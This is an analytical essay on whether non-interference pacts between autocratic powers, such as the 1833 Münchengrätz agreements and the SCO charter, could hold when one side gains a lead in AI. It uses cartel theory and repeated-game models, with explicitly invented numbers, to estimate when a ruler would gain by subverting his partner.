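# Would pacts of non-interference between autocracies survive uneven progress in AI?

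## What autocratic rulers promise one another, and what AI could change

A pact of non-interference between autocracies is an open or tacit agreement between rulers not to undermine one another's regimes. Emperors exchanged such promises in the nineteenth century, and China, Russia and several of their neighbours have a version in a charter today. The parties give up *subversion*, which is action from abroad to remove or cripple a regime without open war, such as backing a coup, arming rebels, sabotage or covert influence.

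AI could change how safe an autocratic ruler is at home and how easily foreigners can threaten him. Suppose several autocratic great powers use AI to secure their rule and then promise to leave one another alone. Each ruler would then have little to fear from his own population, and the other governments would be among the few actors that could still bring him down, so their promise would be very valuable to him if it lasted.

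A pact among powers that AI has made secure in this way is hypothetical. No governments have announced one, and nobody knows whether AI can protect a regime to that degree. The older treaties are documented, but the theory of how such bargains hold or fail consists of models whose conclusions depend on their assumptions. Most claims about how advanced AI would change the balance of power between states are conjecture, though some of it is careful.

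### The parts of a pact

To know what a pact commits anyone to, one has to ask whom it protects, what it forbids, and what follows a breach.

A non-interference pact may protect a ruler, a ruling party or a state, and the difference matters when someone loses power. If a general deposes a president with quiet help from a neighbouring government, that government can argue that it has not broken a pact protecting the state, because the state keeps its borders and international standing. If the pact protects the ruling party, whether the neighbour has broken it depends on whether the general belongs to that party. Only a promise to the president himself clearly covers the case, and that promise presumably ends when he dies. Rulers care a good deal about their own survival in office, but modern treaties usually name states, so a treaty may not give its signatories the protection they want.

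A pact of non-interference is meant to forbid more than an ordinary non-aggression treaty, whose parties promise only not to attack each other with armed force. A government can keep that promise while it shelters a partner's exiled opponents, pays a newspaper to criticise him, or plants malicious software in his interior ministry. A non-interference pact is supposed to cover such acts, but its limits are hard to draw. For example, it may be unclear whether a government interferes when it broadcasts in the partner's language or lets a company sell his citizens a tool that defeats censorship. If the parties leave such questions open, each will settle them in its own favour.

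As for a breach, the parties may agree on expulsion, on retaliation in kind, or on nothing at all.

Some rulers go further and give a *regime guarantee*, a promise to help keep a partner in power. This demands much more than a non-interference pact, which only requires a ruler to forgo whatever he could have gained by meddling. To keep a guarantee, he must send money, police or troops when his partner is weak and the outcome is doubtful. A broken guarantee is also easier to detect, because everyone can see that the promised troops never came, while a well-run plot may stay secret for good. And a guarantee can undermine a non-interference pact, since an ally with the right to send soldiers into a ruler's capital to save him is in a position to back one of his rivals instead.

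### Münchengrätz, 1833

In September 1833 the emperors of Austria and Russia met in the Bohemian town of Münchengrätz, and their ministers put several of these promises in writing. David M. McDonald describes the occasion in the encyclopedia entry *Münchengrätz, Treaty of*. The Ottoman sultan, Mahmud II, had nearly lost his throne to his governor in Egypt, Mehmet Ali, whose army advanced towards Constantinople early that year. The sultan appealed to Nicholas I of Russia, who landed troops near the capital in April and formed an alliance with the sultan in July through the Treaty of Unkiar-Skelessi.

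In the convention of 18 September, Austria and Russia declared that they opposed any regency or change of dynasty in the Ottoman Empire. If either happened, they would refuse to recognise it and would decide together how to protect their own empires from the consequences. In two secret articles, they agreed to cooperate to keep the "Pasha of Egypt" from extending his authority over the Ottoman Empire's European provinces, and to act together in setting up whatever replaced that empire if it collapsed.

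This agreement is unusually explicit that it protects a dynasty. A purely domestic revolution would trigger the refusal of recognition just as a foreign plot would. But the agreement was between two other rulers, both emperors, and the sultan whose throne it concerned was not a party.

A separate agreement, dated the next day, came closer to a pact between the rulers' regimes. It concerned Poland, which Russia, Austria and Prussia had divided among themselves and where Russia had just put down an uprising. The agreement combined promises of aid with promises not to harbour a partner's enemies. The signatories guaranteed each other's Polish provinces and pledged material help against revolutionary movements. They agreed to refuse refuge to traitors and conspirators, keep suspects under watch, and not tolerate plots against the other governments. Austria and Russia also gave each other's troops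 free passage.

Prussia joined the Polish arrangement in a convention at Berlin in October, after weeks of resistance. Its king objected most to another document, in which the three courts asserted a right to intervene when an independent government asked for help against unrest. He feared that it would draw Prussia into other states' troubles. He signed this document on condition that nobody called it a convention, that its articles stayed secret until the parties needed them, and that no one would ask Prussia for material help in Ottoman affairs. He objected less to leaving his partners alone than to having to rescue them, as one would expect, because rescue is the greater burden.

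In McDonald's account, the Ottoman convention was also partly a way for Austria, the side that had fallen behind, to restrain Russia. Russia had gained a dominant position in Constantinople through the July alliance, and the Austrian chancellor, Metternich, weakened that position by binding Russia to act together with Austria. Metternich urged publication of the terms, but they never became public, which led the British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, to conclude that the two empires had agreed to carve up the state they had promised to preserve.

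### The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

The best-known modern wording of the non-interference promise is in the charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), which China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan set up in 2001. The six signed the *Charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* in St Petersburg on 7 June 2002. It entered into force on 19 September 2003, according to the United Nations' record of the treaty, *Charte de l'Organisation de Shanghai pour la coopération* (2002). Not all SCO members are autocracies, since India joined in 2017, but the two largest founders, China and Russia, are.

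Article 2 commits the members to "non-aggression, non-interference in internal affairs", and to neither using nor threatening force. The drafters listed non-aggression and non-interference separately, so they evidently considered them different promises. These promises protect the state and its internal affairs. The text mentions no ruler, party or dynasty, so if a member's leader falls without foreign help, his successor inherits the protection. The SCO (2024) restated the principle in a declaration of 4 July, next to a line about the right of peoples to choose their own political path. Read strictly, that line might be awkward for some of the signatories.

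In the same article, members also undertake to seek "no unilateral military superiority in adjacent areas". The preamble traces the organisation back to agreements of 1996 and 1997 on military confidence and troop reductions along the Chinese border, which suggests that the clause came from them. It makes sense, because a neighbour's promise not to attack is easier to believe if the neighbour also agrees not to build up the means to do so. But the clause covers only military strength near a border. Nothing in the charter limits superiority in computing, or in anything else that a state can build far from the border and use throughout its partner's territory.

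The charter has weak provisions for dealing with a breach. The heads of state may suspend a member that violates it and expel one that persists, but Article 16 requires the consent of every member except the accused. Among the six founders, all five others therefore had to agree, and a single member friendly to the offender could block either penalty. Members are to settle disputes through "consultations and negotiations", and the organisation's own bodies are to check compliance, with no inspectors and no court. A member can also leave on twelve months' notice. The threat of expulsion does little to deter China or Russia, since the organisation would hardly be the same without them, so if either keeps its word, it probably does so for reasons outside the charter.

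The SCO's charter also does not oblige members to save one another's governments. The SCO (2017) says it "does not have the attributes of a defence alliance". Members do cooperate against what they call terrorism, separatism and extremism. Their *Agreement Between the Member States of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* on the Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure, a permanent body based in Tashkent, is based on the need for joint action to secure the "security, and stability of the Parties". This cooperation goes beyond non-interference but falls well short of a guarantee to keep a partner's regime in power. Russia and China made a related promise about computer networks in a 2015 agreement on information security.

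### What autocracies do for one another

Treaty promises are easy to make, so it helps to look at how autocracies behave. In *Understanding and Interrupting Authoritarian Collaboration*, the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), an organisation that supports elections and democratic institutions, reviewed research mainly on the years since the Cold War. The evidence it collected points against scholars' long-held assumption that autocrats cooperate less than democracies do. Authoritarian governments share information, defend one another's repressive methods as legitimate, and support each other through economic and political shocks. They lend each other money and other resources to buy off important groups at home, and they help repress people who have fled abroad. Much of this happens informally. Absolute monarchs, the most secretive rulers in the literature, cooperate intensively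 through unwritten or loosely written arrangements.

IFES finds that autocratic rulers collaborate mainly to protect themselves from threats to their political and personal survival. Research has found little sign that they do it to spread autocracy as an ideology. This slightly improves the prospects of a non-interference pact, because a partner with no ideology to export has one less reason to meddle.

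Autocracies' cooperation against dissidents is weaker evidence than it seems that great powers would keep their promises to one another. IFES distinguishes coordination, which includes self-enforcing agreements, from a harder kind of cooperation in which each party could gain by cheating. Telling a neighbour where his dissidents meet is closer to coordination, because it takes little effort and he will return the favour. A promise not to subvert a rival great power requires the harder kind, because a ruler who could install a friendlier government across the border might gain enormously by breaking it.

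These governments cooperate now because they face common threats, which IFES groups into four kinds: domestic opponents and pro-democracy groups, international stigma, the conditions that donors attach to aid and loans, and security threats. If AI makes domestic opposition hopeless, much of the first threat disappears. The third matters little to great powers, which seldom depend on aid. Two rulers who cooperated because both feared unrest at home would have less reason to do so if that fear faded, and each might become more wary of the other. This is an inference from the survival motive, and no one has observed it, but it suggests caution about applying the record of the past thirty years to much more secure regimes.

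### How AI bears on a regime's safety

Inside a country, AI could loosen two old limits on a ruler's control, attention and loyalty.

No security service can hire enough people to read everything a large population says and writes. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million adults each speak or write 10,000 words a day within reach of a microphone or a network. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 40 minutes to get through one adult's day. Reading everything would take about 67 million hours daily, the work of more than eight million full-time readers. Services have therefore relied on informers and luck. Software that transcribes and reads speech removes the need for these readers, and it can also compare what a person wrote with where he travelled and whom he paid.

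The ruler may still not see every plot. Suppose 10,000 of a country's 100 million adults are plotting, and a system catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 plotters and about a million innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of its suspects would be guilty. That would make it useless to a regime that cared about wrongful arrest, but a regime content to frighten a million people may find it useful, at least for a while.

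The other limit is that a ruler needs people to carry out his orders, and they sometimes refuse. Soldiers decline to fire on crowds, and officers change sides. If machines took over enough of the watching, policing and fighting, such refusals would matter less. It is uncertain how far this can go, or whether AI will produce any *entrenched regimes*, meaning regimes whose surveillance, policing and military control make their removal from within very unlikely.

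The same technology works against a ruler when foreign states use it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what a state might do if it alone had AI that outperformed people at most or all cognitive tasks. They mention devastating cyber-attacks, finely designed influence operations, and new offensive or defensive weapons, though they call these capabilities speculative. The first two matter most to an autocrat. Foreign agents who wanted to persuade a colonel to betray his ruler once had to find him, meet him and risk arrest, whereas an AI system might write to thousands of colonels at once from abroad, in language that sounds natural to them.

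These two effects interact. A ruler who replaces a hundred thousand policemen with one software system has fewer people who might betray him, but he has also created a single target for foreign intelligence services to penetrate. Anyone who secretly controls that system can hide real threats from him, or report false plots until he arrests loyal generals. So an entrenched regime is not necessarily safe from foreign subversion. An *untouchable regime* is one that outsiders can no longer subvert with any effort they would be willing to make. A non-interference pact is worth most to a government that is secure against its own people but still depends heavily on its neighbours' good faith.

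### What could break the promise

The bargain is easiest to picture between rulers who can hurt each other about equally, but their progress in AI may not stay equal. A *lead* is the distance between the best AI one state can use and the best its partner can use, measured in capability or in months. The same lead in months can mean very different gaps in capability. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, a state that is six months behind faces a gap of about 1.4 times. If it doubles every four months, the gap is about 2.8 times. People who compare American and Chinese systems today usually give the gap in months, but a ruler would also want to know the gap in capability.

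The most extreme lead would be a *decisive strategic advantage*, large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and stay in that position. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible. The holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, below what it regards as an unacceptable disaster, which would require meeting several demanding technical conditions at once. A much smaller lead might still spoil a pact if it let one ruler subvert the other's regime more easily than the other could respond.

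Another danger is hidden cheating. The SCO charter's weak remedies begin only once the members know that someone has broken the rules, but after covert influence or a network intrusion they may know only that something went wrong. The weak point is then *attribution*, which means establishing who carried out a hidden action with enough confidence to act on it. A ruler who blames his partner for every conspiracy will destroy a pact that the partner was keeping, but waiting for courtroom proof would let a partner who is cheating continue.

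The hardest case may be one in which nobody has cheated and no one is far ahead yet. A ruler may accept that his partner means what he says today and still fear what the partner will be able to do in five years. Theorists call this a *commitment problem*. Both sides would gain from a deal, but one of them will later have reason to break it, so the other cannot rely on it. This fear can lead to *preventive action*, which means striking now because you expect the other side to be stronger later. (Pre-emptive action answers an attack you believe is imminent.) The threat does not have to be real. Patell and Guest argue that adversaries might take extreme steps against the United States merely because they perceived its AI programme as a danger to their survival, even if a decisive advantage were technically impossible.

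Patell and Guest's paper is about American promises to America's rivals, but its reasoning applies at least as well to two autocrats. They describe a power shift problem, in which a state grows so much stronger that the consequences restraining it today look trivial beside what it could seize. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people who decide, or their aims, change after the promise is made. The second problem probably matters more where one man decides. He may keep his promise for as long as he lives, but his partner cannot know who will inherit his AI systems.

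## The pact as a cartel: when keeping the promise pays

Two rulers who promise to leave each other's regimes alone are in much the same position as two firms that have secretly agreed to keep prices high. Both do well while both comply, but either could do better for a while by cheating, and neither can take the other to court. Economists have studied firms in this position since the 1960s, and their theory gives a precise condition under which keeping the promise is better than cheating. That condition assumes the injured party will still be there to retaliate, which is usually true of firms but may not be true of rulers.

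### How a cartel holds without a court

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to charge more than they could if they competed. Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that the members must enforce this agreement, because a member who secretly breaks it earns more than one who keeps it. He concluded that enforcement mostly means finding out who has cut prices. Once the other members know about a secret discount, they match it and the cheat loses his advantage.

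Cartel members often detect cheating statistically. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game. A player who loses 20 of 50 rounds, when chance would give about 15 losses, may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 of 1,000 should suspect the die.

Retaliation is the other half of enforcement, and the standard account of it goes back to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). Unlike most early work on repeated games, the paper let players care less about the distant future than about today, as Fudenberg and Maskin later noted. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, presents a simple version for students. Everyone cooperates until someone breaches, and then all the players permanently return to what they would do if they met only once. This strategy, called a grim trigger, can sustain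 any outcome that every player prefers to the one-off result, provided that the players are patient enough.

The *discount factor* measures how patient that is. It is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next period compared with this one, and the usual symbol is δ. Let C be what a ruler gets in each period while both sides keep the pact, D what he gets in the one period in which he cheats, and N what he gets in every period after the pact has broken down. If he keeps his word, the whole stream is worth

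C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

If he cheats, he gets D once and N from then on, which is worth

D + δN/(1 − δ).

Keeping the pact pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The top of the fraction is what he gains by cheating for one period, and the bottom is how far his payoff then drops, from the period when he cheats to the breakdown. If C = 1, D = 2 and N = 0.4, the threshold is 1/1.6, or 0.625. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 would get 10 from keeping the pact and 5.6 from breaking it, so he keeps it. At 0.5 he would get 2 from keeping it and 2.4 from breaking it, so he cheats.

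A ruler's discount factor depends on how likely he is to stay in power as well as on his temperament. Suppose he would give next year 95 per cent of this year's weight if he were sure to be in power, and cares about nothing that happens after he falls. With a 40 per cent risk of losing power each year, his discount factor is 0.57 and the pact fails. If AI cut that risk to 1 per cent, his discount factor would rise to 0.94 and the pact would hold easily. On this reasoning, entrenched autocrats should be very reliable partners.

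The partner's speed of response also matters, because a period here is however long cheating goes unpunished. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the pact in the example survives if the partner takes four years to respond (0.9⁴ is about 0.66) and fails if he takes five (0.9⁵ is about 0.59).

Friedman's result shows that cooperation between patient players is possible, but not that it will happen. Constant plotting between two rulers is also stable, since neither gains by being the only one to stop. Still, people in laboratories behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had subjects play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does. A random draw decided whether play continued, and subjects cheated less when another round was more likely.

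*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing human-level AI at a baseline pace and racing ahead with less attention to risk. If both believe that the dangers of racing outweigh the benefits of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, although they may still race. In this model, the country that comes second still receives a positive payoff because it can adopt what the winner has built. Coming second would be worth less to a ruler whose pact partner then overthrew him.

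### When cheating removes the punisher

A firm that undercuts its rivals still has to compete with them the next month, and they can retaliate by cutting their own prices. But if a ruler secretly backs a coup in a neighbouring country and it succeeds, the leader who would have retaliated is dead, in prison or in exile, and the new leader may owe his position to the ruler who broke the pact. So a ruler who backs a coup risks retaliation only if it fails.

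A small model shows how much this changes. Suppose the pact is worth 1 to a ruler in every period. He can break it by trying to replace his partner's regime, which succeeds with probability s. If the attempt succeeds, he gets v in every period from then on, where v is more than 1. If it fails, his partner becomes hostile and he gets h in every period, where h is less than 1. For simplicity, the attempt has no downside except the risk of failure, its outcome is immediate, and he can try only once.

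Keeping the pact is worth 1/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth

[s × v + (1 − s) × h]/(1 − δ).

Both amounts contain the same factor, 1/(1 − δ), so it cancels. Breaking the pact pays when

s > (1 − h)/(v − h).

With v = 1.5 and h = 0.4, the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 55 per cent, and it no longer depends on the discount factor. An impatient ruler and a patient one will break the pact at the same odds, because the patient one puts more value on both a lasting peace and a lasting victory. The entrenched autocrat who earlier looked like an excellent partner is therefore no safer than anyone else.

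The threshold depends heavily on the stakes:

| Value of each period after a failed attempt (h) | Success worth 1.1 per period | Success worth 1.5 per period | Success worth 3 per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (a chill in relations) | 67% | 29% | 9% |
| 0.4 (lasting hostility) | 86% | 55% | 23% |
| 0 (all benefits lost) | 91% | 67% | 33% |
| −1 (worse than having nothing, as in a war) | 95% | 80% | 50% |

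These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure v or h for a real government. But they do show that once patience no longer protects a pact, it is safest when rulers would gain little from a successful plot and lose a great deal from a failed one. If they expect failure to bring only a few angry statements, even a plot that will probably fail may be worth trying.

The result depends on the strong assumption that victory is permanent. Suppose instead that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the new government next door turns hostile, leaving the ruler who installed it with 0.4 a year from then on. For a ruler with a discount factor of 0.9, even certain success is then worth the equivalent of only 0.98 a year, slightly less than the pact, so he should never break it. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.5 cares less about the future, and he gains from breaking the pact if his chance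 of success is above 60 per cent. So when victories tend not to last, patient rulers are again more likely to keep the pact.

The AI that makes a pact attractive to rulers might also make breaking it more rewarding. A ruler who overthrows his neighbour could supply the new government with the same surveillance and policing systems that keep him in power at home. If that cut the yearly risk of a reversal from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the patient ruler, who previously never gained from breaking the pact, would gain whenever his chance of success was above 64 per cent. Whether AI can keep an unpopular client in power for decades is conjecture.

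If an attempt requires a large sacrifice up front, patience can even make a ruler more likely to break the pact. Suppose he must give up 1, the value of one period of peace, to mount a plot with a 60 per cent chance of success. Let v and h again be 1.5 and 0.4, and let victory again be permanent. Breaking the pact then brings an average gain of 0.06 per period. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 values the stream of gains at 0.6, which is less than he must give up. At 0.95 he values it at 1.2, and he goes ahead. Like any investment, the plot requires a sacrifice now for gains later, so it appeals more to patient rulers.

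### Victory as an investment

Economists who study armed conflict have made the same argument in more general models. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found that two sides in conflict can waste more resources when they value the future more. Waste also rises when their resources could grow faster and when conflict is more effective. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) built a model in which open conflict breaks out even though neither side is misinformed about the other. The two sides interact for a limited number of periods, and conflict becomes more likely as they care more about the later ones.

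McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, extended the argument to a relationship with no fixed end. Two adversaries compete for a prize in each period, and both must keep paying for arms because neither can trust a promise to disarm. They can divide the prize peacefully, and one can pay the other to keep the peace. Fighting destroys part of the prize, but only in the period when it happens. It also eliminates the loser, so the winner takes the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs arms.

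Fighting therefore has a cost now and a saving later. Call the value that fighting destroys L, and the two sides' combined spending on arms in each period E. From the next period on, the saving is worth δE/(1 − δ). This is larger than L when

δ > L/(E + L).

The two sides fight above that level and settle below it. Peace is expensive because both sides lose the money they spend on arms. Side payments cannot prevent the fight, because they only move money between the adversaries and do not recover that loss. The fight can happen even when the two sides are equally strong and stay that way.

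In the working-paper version, *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2009), adversaries who choose how much to arm do so more heavily the more they value the future, because the stakes of a possible fight are larger. If fighting would destroy half of one period's prize, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles what each side spends on arms, which makes peace even more expensive.

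Autocrats under a pact would have expenses of this kind. Since they could not be sure that their partner was keeping the promise, they would still have to hunt for its agents, check the loyalty of generals and guard their networks. Suppose this guarding takes 0.2 out of the 1 that the pact is worth in each period. With v = 1.5 and h = 0.4 as before, the lowest success rate at which breaking the pact is worthwhile falls from 55 per cent to 36 per cent.

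McBride and Skaperdas also tested their prediction on 72 people at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two players had 100 points to divide per round. If both chose to split, each got 20 points every round, which was half the total minus a fee of 30. If either chose to flip, a computerised coin toss picked a winner. The winner received 40 points in the first round, after paying the fee and 30 points for damage, and 100 in each later round. The loser paid the 30-point fee in the first round and got nothing afterwards. The experimenters varied the chance that a match would continue to another round, which plays the role of the discount factor. By the formula, players should switch from splitting to flipping when that chance rises above 30/(60 + 30), or one third.

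| | No further round | 50% chance of another round | 75% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points from splitting | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Expected points from flipping | 5 | 55 | 155 |
| Choices to flip | 27% | 63% | 66% |
| Matches settled peacefully | 51% | 13% | 8% |

The participants chose conflict far more often when a match might continue. Raising the chance of continuation from 50 to 75 per cent made no statistically significant difference overall, although it made conflict much more profitable. Even when conflict was clearly unprofitable, participants chose it more than a quarter of the time, so some were confused or liked to gamble. Either player could force the coin toss, so few matches ended peacefully. A pact between rulers has the same weakness, because either one can break it.

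This is good evidence that people see the logic of a lasting victory when someone explains it to them. It is weak evidence about whether rulers face such a choice, because the experimenters built the permanent victory into the rules and set a rather low payoff for peace. Over a long match, a winner got five times as much per round as someone who had settled. In the model of the pact, that is v = 5 and h = 0, so an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 20 per cent, and the coin gave players a 50 per cent chance. An autocrat who lives well under his pact has much more to lose than these players did.

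Other experiments give more hope for peace. In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden, 2014), people divided their effort between producing things and seizing them from others. When the same people met repeatedly, some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after much early conflict. To stop, players had to make themselves vulnerable and refrain from taking what a defeated opponent had. They could learn to do this because the relationship continued after a defeat. Rulers might learn it too if their regimes can survive a failed or partly successful plot.

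McBride and Skaperdas accept that repeated play might sustain peace in some settings like theirs, though war would also remain a possible outcome. They argue only that one can no longer assume that a longer future favours peace, which seems right. Whether it does so for a pact between autocrats depends on how likely a plot is to destroy the other regime and how long the winner can keep what he has won.

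### How long real cartels last

Theory cannot settle how often such agreements succeed, even among firms. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed a wide range of empirical studies and found that cartels last about five years on average, though many break up in less than a year and many others last far longer. Perhaps the members of the short-lived cartels never found a workable arrangement, while those in the longer-lasting ones learned to police one another.

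In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), the same two economists studied a sample of international cartels. According to Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency*, the 1990s cartels in that sample lasted eight years on average. Of these, 79 per cent exchanged sales figures so that members could check for cheating, and a third had agreed on transfers between members.

Their findings on what ends a cartel are more useful here than the averages:

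- The risk of a break-up rose significantly after 1995, when competition authorities stepped up their action against international cartels.
- Changes in the discount rates of individual firms affected how long a cartel lasted, but changes in market interest rates did not.
- Cartels with a compensation scheme, meaning a plan for dealing with swings in demand, were significantly less likely to break up.
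- Cartels whose members retaliated against suspected cheating were significantly more likely to collapse without any help from the authorities.

The finding about retaliation fits Friedman's theory, in which the threat of retaliation holds a cartel together and, if it works, nobody has to carry it out. Levenstein and Suslow write that "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Members may also retaliate because the agreement is already in trouble. Either way, a pact in which two autocrats regularly expel each other's diplomats and answer one hacking campaign with another is probably close to its end.

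Individual discount rates matter among rulers too. Just as a cartel can fail because one member is desperate for money this year, a pact may fail because one ruler fears for his position, even if the international climate is calm.

The averages should not be applied to governments. They come almost entirely from discovered cartels, and Stigler had already pointed out that successful conspiracies are less likely to be discovered. Even so, most autocrats would want a pact to last longer than five or eight years, because a partner who organised a coup after that could still remove them from power.

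### What carries over to rulers

Stigler's calculation about secret discounts also fits subversion. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any one discount, a firm that gives it to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being discovered, and with 1,000 customers discovery is practically certain. He predicted that cartel members would keep to the agreed price for small buyers but secretly undercut one another for a few large ones. Similarly, a foreign service that used AI to write to 1,000 officers would almost certainly be discovered if each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the message. Winning over the commander of the palace guard is more like giving a discount to one very large customer. A pact might therefore do more to discourage mass campaigns than to prevent a plot with one well-placed man, although proving who ran a campaign is harder than discovering it.

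Weak cartels can also survive if their members agree to less. Stigler expected firms that detect cheating slowly to set prices only a little above the competitive level, so that cheating gains little, or to limit the agreement to areas where they can police it. Rulers could likewise limit their pact to promises they can check. They could, for example, agree to close the training camps of each other's armed exiles but leave broadcasts out of the pact. Such a pact would be easier to keep but would protect each ruler less.

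Rulers can guard against cheating in ways that are legally risky for firms. Stigler thought the best way to prevent secret price cuts was to fix each member's share of the market, with inspection of output and payments to even out gains and losses. Assigning each customer to one seller works almost as well. These arrangements are easy to detect, so firms that fear competition law tend to avoid them. Regulators increasingly broke up cartels after 1995, but autocrats have no regulator above them. They could openly divide third countries into spheres of influence, admit inspectors or pay each other compensation. The charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation provides for very little of this.

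The comparison with firms fails most seriously on evidence of cheating. A firm that cuts its price gains only if it wins customers from its rivals, who can see their own sales fall. A rival may need months to be sure of the cause, but it loses only some sales in the meantime. A plot against a regime need not cause any such losses while it is being prepared. The officers involved can carry on with their normal duties, so the first clear sign may be the coup itself.

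## What a lead in AI does to the bargain

In the model so far, the two rulers are equally able to overthrow each other or to punish a failed plot. A lead in AI ends that equality. Economists know a fair amount about cartels with unequal members, and most of their findings are discouraging for the weaker member.

### Unequal firms

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) reviews the features of an industry that help or hinder collusion, and argues that unequal costs hinder it. A firm with lower costs may gain more by undercutting its rival, and it has less to fear from the price war that follows, because it can still make money at prices its rival cannot match.

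The condition for keeping a cartel agreement, δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N), is harder to meet for a firm that can still profit in a price war. Suppose two firms share a market equally and customers will pay up to 10 for a unit. One firm makes a unit for 4 and the other for 6. While they collude, the cheaper producer earns 6 on half the units, or an average of 3 per unit sold in the market. If it undercuts its rival, it earns 6 on every unit for one period. In the price war that follows, it can keep the whole market by charging just under 6 and earn about 2 per unit. It therefore needs a discount factor of at least (6 − 3)/(6 − 2), or 0.75. The other firm earns nothing in a price war and needs only 0.5. If that firm's costs rose to 7, the cheaper producer would earn as much from the price war as from the cartel, and would not keep the agreement however patient it was.

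The weaker firm can make the stronger one somewhat more willing to keep the agreement by accepting a smaller share of the market. If the lower-cost producer gets 60 per cent, both firms need a discount factor of at least 0.6. That is easier to meet than 0.75, but harder than the 0.5 that would be enough for equals.

Ivaldi and colleagues also argue that the mere prospect of a breakthrough weakens a cartel. If either of two firms might soon invent something that drives the other out of business, their cartel will probably end soon whether or not anyone cheats, since the inventor will no longer need it and the loser will be gone. A firm that cheats therefore puts less future profit at risk, and its rival may not be around to retaliate. The profit from undercutting today is unchanged, so cheating becomes more attractive.

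Two equal firms that would otherwise need a discount factor of 0.5 to sustain a cartel need 0.625 if there is a 20 per cent chance in each period that one of them makes such a breakthrough. At 40 per cent they need 0.83, and above 50 per cent the cartel cannot hold at all. The size of the inventor's prize makes no difference here, because cheating does not change a firm's chance of winning it. But a ruler who breaks a pact by planting agents in his partner's government may also get hold of his partner's AI research, which would give him another reason to cheat.

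Some evidence suggests that regulators expect collusion mainly between equals. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, studied how the European Commission judged mergers that might lead to unspoken collusion. The Commission rarely expected collusion, and when it did, the market usually had two firms of roughly the same size. These findings show what officials believed, which is weaker evidence than what firms did.

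### Adding a lead to the model

In the model of the pact, a ruler gains by trying to overthrow his partner when

s > (1 − h)/(v − h).

Here s is his chance of success, v is what each later period is worth to him if he succeeds, and h is what it is worth if he fails. Keeping the pact is worth 1. A lead in AI can change all of these, but it affects s and h most directly.

The leader's AI raises s if it helps his agents find disloyal officers, write to them convincingly or break into government networks. The partner's AI lowers s if it helps him watch those officers and guard those networks. If both sides improve at the same pace, the effects may cancel out.

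Suppose, for illustration, that an autocrat's plot against an equally capable partner has a 10 per cent chance of success, and that the odds of success rise in proportion to the ratio of the attacker's AI capability to his partner's. If both sides double their capability, the chance stays at 10 per cent. It rises to 18 per cent if only the attacker doubles his, to 31 per cent if he is four times as capable as his partner, and to 53 per cent if he is ten times as capable.

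A lead also changes h, because a weaker partner can do less to punish a failed plot. The table shows how large an advantage the leader would need before it would benefit from breaking the pact, and how many months ahead it would have to be to have that advantage at two speeds of progress.

| Assumptions | Chance of success needed | Advantage in AI needed | Lead if capability doubles every 4 months | Lead if capability doubles every year |
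|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting hostility after failure (v = 1.5, h = 0.4) | 55% | 11 times | 14 months | 41 months |
| Weakened retaliation (v = 1.5, h = 0.8) | 29% | 3.6 times | 7 months | 22 months |
| Nuclear retaliation (v = 1.5, h = −5) | 92% | 108 times | 27 months | 81 months |
| Victory worth little (v = 1.05, h = 0.4) | 92% | 108 times | 27 months | 81 months |

Nobody knows whether the odds of a coup rise with AI capability in this way, and there is no agreed scale for measuring capability, so the months in the table are not forecasts.

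The effects on s and h also reinforce each other. A leader with four times his partner's capability has a 31 per cent chance of success, which is too low to justify a plot if failure means lasting hostility. If the same lead also weakens his partner's retaliation, 31 per cent is enough. In the extreme case, where his partner can do nothing to hurt him or his regime, h equals 1 and the threshold falls to zero. Any chance of success then makes a plot worthwhile unless something outside the pact deters him.

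The direction of the lead matters as well as its size. If v = 1.5 and h = 0.4, a leader with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 60 per cent chance of success today gets 10 from keeping the pact for good and 10.6 from breaking it now. But if his lead is growing and his chance will be 90 per cent next year, keeping the pact this year and breaking it next year is worth 13.5, so he will wait. His partner can learn very little about his intentions from his good behaviour in the meantime.

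If his lead is shrinking and his chance will be only 20 per cent next year, he does best to act at once. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a similar danger in cartels, which are hardest to sustain when demand peaks, because cheating then brings the largest gain and the retaliation comes after demand has fallen.

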